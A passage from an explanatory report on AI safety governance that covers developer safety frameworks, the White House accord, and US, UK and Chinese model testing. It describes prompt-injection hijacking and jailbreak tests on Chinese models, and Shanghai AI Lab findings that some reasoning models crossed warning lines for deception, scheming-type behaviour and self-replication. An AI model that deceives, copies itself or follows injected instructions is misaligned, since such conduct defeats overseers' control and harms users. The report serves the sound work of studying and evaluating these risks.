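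Nvidia was the only one of the seven to appear on a later version of METR's list. Z.ai still had no published framework in July 2026, more than two years after it promised one. Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, none of them Chinese, also missed the deadline and were still absent from METR's later list. But twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China eventually published something, and none of the three from China did.

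### How independent reviewers scored the developers

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have managed severe risks for decades. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge.

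Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. These scores are low, but a comparison with nuclear power may be too demanding for such a young industry. The team therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by using practices that already exist.

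Nearly all the frameworks shared some gaps. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. None scored above 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The study's scores are based on what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. The team also used a standard that SaferAI's own researchers had developed, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. The team could not score the Chinese developers because they had published no frameworks.

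The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Chinese developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and could weight the indicators in each area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A counts as 4 points and an F as 0.

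| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
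| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Chinese companies are all in the lower half, but xAI and Mistral are too, so nationality explains less than the absence of Chinese frameworks would suggest. Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't explain much either. Z.ai signed them and Alibaba did not, but their ratings differ by only a hundredth of a point. The experts thought the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation, which applies whether or not a company has promised anything.

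The index probably favours companies that communicate openly in English and deal with the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the whole gap. A more serious problem is that a careful company that publishes little looks the same as a careless one. The institute acknowledges this and gave the experts a guide to Chinese rules so they would not judge every company by American habits.

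### The framework from Shanghai

The most detailed Chinese safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It has two levels of threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings, after which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit who can use the model. Red lines mark intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend its development or deployment, a commitment that the Chinese industry pledge does not include.

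The lab uses the framework to test models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the latest of its technical reports on this work. So at least one Chinese organisation publishes both its thresholds and its tests.

Few developers outside the lab appear to have adopted the Shanghai framework. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework of any kind at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Any of them could be using the Shanghai framework internally, but outsiders couldn't hold them to it.

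Chinese developers have nevertheless taken some precautions without a public framework. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot limited what Kimi would do in offensive hacking, according to the autumn 2026 issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. These steps matter more to the public than a well-written policy that a company ignores, but a company that never announced a rule can drop it without anybody noticing.

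### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

A promise to halt development and deployment used to be a normal part of a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions under which developers would do so if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was the earliest of these frameworks and the model for several others. It had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

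Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, a company that takes fewer precautions still builds the dangerous model a few months later. The careful company also loses money and influence it could have used to improve safety. Amodei makes the same argument about the United States and China.

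A promise to stop only matters when stopping would hurt the developer, but a developer near the frontier almost always has a close rival. Two months before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues had warned about such conditions, writing that standards across the industry could weaken together if each company measures its risks against those its competitors are taking. The Future of Life Institute's experts made a similar complaint in July. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework.

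Anthropic may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because signatories can change their approach if they explain why. But the new condition is hard to reconcile with the original promise, which allowed no exception for competition.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms everyone could verify. In Seoul, each company had promised to stop on its own, but now the leading American companies would need an agreement with Chinese developers, most of which never made the Seoul promise.

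### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

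1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside.
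4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

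The accord addresses a weakness in the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues had found that most companies scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive, and that independent oversight was largely absent. The change could be large for xAI, because the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. To keep its commitment, xAI now needs such a team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

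But the companies promised much less about the models themselves than they had in Seoul. The four layers include no thresholds, no duty to publish the auditors' findings and no promise to stop. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works even as it shows that a model is getting more dangerous. There is also no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might reduce this problem.

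### Do voluntary pledges change anything?

Critics can point to many broken or delayed promises. At Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access by late April 2024. The promises themselves may also be weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has broken a promise.

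The Seoul deadline is good evidence on the other side. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the summit. Within a year, eight more signatories had published one, including Amazon and Naver, which the public doesn't usually associate with catastrophic risk. Some would probably have done so anyway, but a public promise with a deadline and a published list of who had kept it must have made delay more embarrassing.

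The evidence on an earlier set of pledges is more mixed. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well each had kept them. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored at least 66 per cent. The other ten averaged about 41 per cent. The forum publishes technical advice on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped its members. But companies that signed earlier also scored higher, so the companies already most interested in safety may simply be the ones that sign first and join associations.

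The pledges have probably had their largest effect through legislation. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and those that sign must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Lawmakers could write these rules more easily because companies had already produced frameworks. It is unclear what counts as a violation in California, and because companies can be fined for breaking their own promises, the law also gives them a reason to promise less.

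## How the American and British institutes test models

Under most of these pledges, a developer tests its own models and decides whether they are safe enough. CAISI and UK AISI can give a second opinion. They run similar tests on American and Chinese models, but American companies provide their models by agreement, while the institutes test Chinese models from outside.

### What changed at CAISI

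The US AI Safety Institute was founded in November 2023 under President Joe Biden. It was meant to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and run a consortium on responsible development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within a week of returning to office but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

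The work changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. CAISI still tests models for abilities that could help with hacking or biological and chemical weapons, and still depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI's main tasks no longer include the old institute's wider aims, such as making AI more transparent.

The bigger change is that CAISI now has a role in the competition with China. It assesses foreign models, checks them for back doors and other hidden behaviour, and tracks how widely people use them. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

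CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

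In September Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Probably for that reason, CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its evaluations of Chinese models all appeared under the older name.

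Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration wants the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

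The centre has become quieter. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations. On 24 November it published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February. ("Uplift" is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.) The guide covers how to test models rather than the test results that members of Congress had asked about.

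### What the agreements give each side

The institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta does not appear in either announcement.

CAISI's agreements with developers let the US government examine models before their public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on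 national security risks.

Developers mainly get expertise that they can't easily hire. Government specialists can see classified weapons research that a company's own staff usually can't, and without it the staff may struggle to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, so a company shouldn't have to deal with several agencies separately. Some companies may hope that voluntary tests will make compulsory ones less likely.

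NIST announced no minimum period for testing. UK AISI has recently extended its own partnership with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum.

### A test from access to release

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the developers released them. The basic steps are much the same today, but the tasks are harder.

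Testing begins when the developer gives the testers access to a model. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so neither company has to hand over the weights. The testers also need to know which safeguards are switched on. A commercial model is usually trained to refuse some requests and surrounded by separate filters that block dangerous material. For the capability scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters, although the models could still refuse. Removing the filters is useful because testers can't tell from a blocked request whether the model could have done the task.

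In 2024 the institutes warned that they had tested for a short period with limited resources, and that more time or resources might have led to more findings. They also limit how long a model can work on each task, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI gives a model five attempts at a short hacking task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for a long simulated attack.

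In 2024 the two institutes tested models for skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested how well Claude's safeguards held. Hacking is the best documented of these subjects in 2026. UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 used 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest suit a specialist with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI also sets longer exercises in simulated computer networks to test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one.

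The testers must then decide what counts as success. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result. Such a test would miss a serious mistake that an agent made in the process of booking the right flight. The institutes' hacking tests avoid part of this problem because they record how far a model gets through an attack. But they are designed to measure what a model can do when told to attack, so they reveal less about whether it would behave safely in ordinary work.

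In the 2024 tests, the institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before release. The public rarely learns what a developer changed as a result. An exception came in September 2025, when OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The case is small, but it shows that outside testers can find problems a well-funded developer has missed.

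The developer still decides whether to release the model, although an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government a little more time with some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and determines which models reach it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

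The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and judges the models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres the government already funds check the evaluation standards. Classified tests also make international cooperation harder. The United States can compare a public test with partners fairly easily, but it would have to be much more careful with a classified one, even among allies.

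The White House accord of September raises another question, which Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn put to the Associated Press: if the largest companies set up internal checks and hire their own outside evaluators, "what role does government testing actually play"? The best answer is probably that government testers are more independent. A company can limit what a hired evaluator sees, or end the contract. It can also refuse to cooperate with CAISI, but it doesn't pay CAISI's staff, and it can't offer them access to classified knowledge.

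### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published four evaluations of Chinese models on its own between September 2025 and July 2026, and a fifth with UK AISI.

| Published | Chinese models | Main comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark and less secure |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
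| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind, but good value |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind the leaders at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek sell, so it did not have to send its private test questions to China.

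The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 was the broadest, with 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. An American model also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. CAISI tested security by trying to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow them as the American frontier models. R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

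NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Political bias like this has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it falls within CAISI's instruction to look for malign foreign influence. According to the same evaluation, the government was interested partly because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

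Kimi K2 Thinking did better on most of the tests but did not close the gap. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, it scored 40 per cent, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on problems from a mathematics tournament (93.1 to 91.8). CAISI found that the model's political censorship depended heavily on the language. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

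By May 2026 the cost comparison had reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about six months after the American model it matched overall. It was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. It was also much harder to hijack than CAISI's earlier results might suggest. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, though attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models. Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused practical attack work that had no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions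 more often and in more detail than the American models did.

Kimi K3 was an unusual case because Moonshot released it on 16 July but did not plan to publish its weights until the end of the month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it between those dates, and ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting it. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

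On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much. The largest difference was in the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved in about half of the 41 tasks and K3 never achieved.

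### Is the comparison fair?

Lutnick gave critics an easy reason to doubt CAISI's motives when he presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American technology, so it benefits if customers avoid DeepSeek. CAISI's choice of what to test raises the same doubt, because it checks for Chinese government narratives and reports no similar test for American ones.

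CAISI's wording can also be harsher than its results justify. In December it called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That fits Cybench, where the two models scored the same. But on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, K2 scored 50.5 per cent to V3.1's 36.7, a gain most people would call more than modest. K2 also scored about seven points higher on each of the two mathematics tests.

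However, CAISI has also published results that help Chinese companies. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was good value and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. CAISI would be unlikely to report this if it only wanted to discourage people from using Chinese models. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. For both models, it first reproduced some of the developer's own results. Its test results therefore deserve more trust than the political statements that accompany them.

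The comparison of safeguards has a more serious weakness, because all the American models in the July 2026 tests were closed and all the Chinese ones were open. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own server. The results may therefore reflect the difference between closed and open models as much as the difference between American and Chinese ones. CAISI could address this by including an open American model, as it did in 2025 when it tested gpt-oss alongside DeepSeek.

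CAISI's choice makes sense for a company that wants to install GLM-5.2 on its own computers, because the company will get the model in the condition CAISI tested. The results are weaker evidence of how careful Z.ai is, since Z.ai could add filters to its own service. CAISI accepts that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also treats its figures as the minimum a determined user could get from an open model, since users can remove the refusals.

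The hacking scores have a similar problem, but in the opposite direction. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off, although ordinary customers get them with the filters on. So although GPT-5.5 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, a criminal may get more help from GLM-5.2. The filters therefore matter when the scores are used to judge danger, and not only technical progress.

Outsiders also can't repeat some of the tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, CAISI's private programming benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. This gap is one of the main reasons CAISI rejects Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranks close to Opus 4.8 in coding. Keeping the benchmark private is a reasonable precaution, but it means a Chinese developer has to trust a test that a rival government both wrote and scored.

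### UK AISI's measurement of the gap in hacking

A British test is useful here because UK AISI has no instruction to show that America is ahead. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it thought were probably the best open models at hacking when they came out. The gap matters to UK AISI because it gives defenders time to prepare before the same skills become available without a developer's filters or monitoring.

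The institute gave both models 70 short tasks. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models did less well in the 32-step simulated attack, which the institutes later used to test Kimi K3. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. So the published estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4 Pro lags on long attacks.

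The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make roughly 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same place every time, but they could help a lot on tasks it sometimes completes.

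UK AISI reports several limits to its results. It made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and it can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model, so a good result there doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

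The estimate may also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had caught up with models from before those jumps, and UK AISI does not claim to know whether open models will match the newer ones as fast.

CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking skills close to those of Opus 4.6 on at least some tests. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the American result as propaganda. But the two institutes work closely together, and CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, software UK AISI developed, so a Chinese developer might reasonably want a third opinion.

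### Tested by agreement or from outside

An American developer with an agreement can learn about a dangerous flaw in time to fix it. It can explain how its safeguards work, supply a version of the model without them and discuss the results with the testers. The institutes usually start testing a Chinese open-weight model after its weights are public, when any findings mostly help the developer with its next model.

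One advantage of testing from outside is that the developer can't set conditions, so the institute is free to publish what it finds. CAISI has published detailed reports on Chinese models, while the public has seen only a fraction of its work on American ones. A Chinese company could conclude from this record that cooperating with CAISI would mostly give a rival government more material. It could also conclude that CAISI will test its models anyway, so the company might as well help correct mistakes in the reports before publication.

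All the developers in CAISI's announced agreements are American. Neither institute reports any help from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai in its evaluations of their models. The most likely exception is the evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI had planned to wait for the weights, but tested the model with CAISI before Moonshot published them. The institutes did not explain how they got access, and they may have used the service that Moonshot was already offering to the public.

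## How China organises AI safety work

China divides the work that CAISI and UK AISI do among several organisations. CnAISDA represents China in dealings with foreign institutes, the internet regulator registers AI services, a standards committee writes technical guidance, and several laboratories and think tanks test models. A handful of people hold posts in more than one of these organisations, so the system is more connected than it appears.

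### How CnAISDA came about

When Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley Park, Chinese scientists who worried about advanced AI had no equivalent at home. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how they got one. In June 2024, several of the Chinese speakers at a conference run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Communist Party's leaders set the goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, though they didn't specify which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one.

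CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, as the government chose not to make any single one the national AI safety institute. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified most of its members as doing work similar to that of the foreign institutes.

Its founding members include two universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and four research institutes: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The last two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Center is a surprising choice because it mostly supports industry associations and has little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination or represent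 the interests of economic development.

Tsinghua University is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA lists an address and phone number there. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. His colleague Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also works at Tsinghua, introduced CnAISDA internationally in a newspaper article, although CnAISDA's website doesn't mention her.

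Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Nobody has publicly explained how CnAISDA's relationship with the government works, and Singer and colleagues could only suggest that the backing came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. UK AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, and there is no public sign that any developer gives it access to unreleased ones. In July 2026 it still described itself as a "collaborative network".

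### What CnAISDA has produced

At its launch, the association circulated six proposals for international cooperation. It wanted the United Nations to be the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. CnAISDA was more ambitious on thresholds than the governments at the Paris summit, which had left them out of their statement.

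The proposal about dangerous models is hard to reconcile with most Chinese developers' practice of publishing their models' weights. In her article, Fu defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems. That argument is reasonable for ordinary flaws but weaker for a model that can help build a weapon, because developers can't take back weights once they have published them.

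Since then, CnAISDA has mostly held events and put its name to shared texts, including the expanded industry pledge of July 2025. The best documented event is a closed-door meeting on testing and standards in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, described in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. All the technical work presented there came from CnAISDA's member institutions, and CnAISDA doesn't appear to have published a model test in its own name.

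### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the most direct power over developers. Under rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its security and register it with the regulator. The assessment is mainly about politically sensitive content, according to Singer and colleagues. The regulator is therefore probably more likely to object to a chatbot's political content than to any dangerous information it provides about viruses. Officials softened the rules before issuing them, and the final version puts equal emphasis on development and safety.

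The regulator has been slow to add binding rules since. It prefers to exert influence through TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new obligations for developers.

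TC260's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and suggests technical measures against them. The committee published the first version in 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third in September 2026. The second version classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks it may become a foundation for future policy. For now it is guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

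In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, as its chair and someone from CAICT as one of the deputies. Two of CnAISDA's member organisations therefore help run the group, which drafts national standards. At its first meeting Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

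The committee's priorities for 2026 are more ordinary and include data protection, AI companions that imitate people, guardrails, and agent safety. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. It concentrates on practical dangers such as data leaks, though in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI saw signs of concern about human control in some of the proposed measures. According to Concordia AI, the regulator drew attention in September 2026 to biological risks and to loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. Officials have not yet required developers to test for these dangers before releasing a model.

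### What the Chinese tests have found

CAICT tests Chinese models more regularly than any other organisation, and companies take part through the AI Industry Alliance. In 2025 it published results on only two subjects: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it released a much broader benchmark that also covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

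The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list of benchmarks, and Concordia AI could not find out when CAICT would test the rest. The first results of the year were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many of them could not reliably refuse a malicious task.

Shanghai AI Lab has gone further on catastrophic risks. In July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab reported tests in seven areas:

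- hacking
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that a model carries out without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself
- collusion between models

For each risk, the lab's researchers considered where people would use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. They then used the yellow and red lines from the lab's framework to sort the models into zones. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, crossed it.

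The finding on hacking is probably out of date, given the jumps that UK AISI measured in spring 2026. In their February report, Liu and colleagues had already made the lab's hacking tests harder by adding 17 difficult scenarios. They also added a method for repairing software flaws automatically, in which one side attacks and the other defends.

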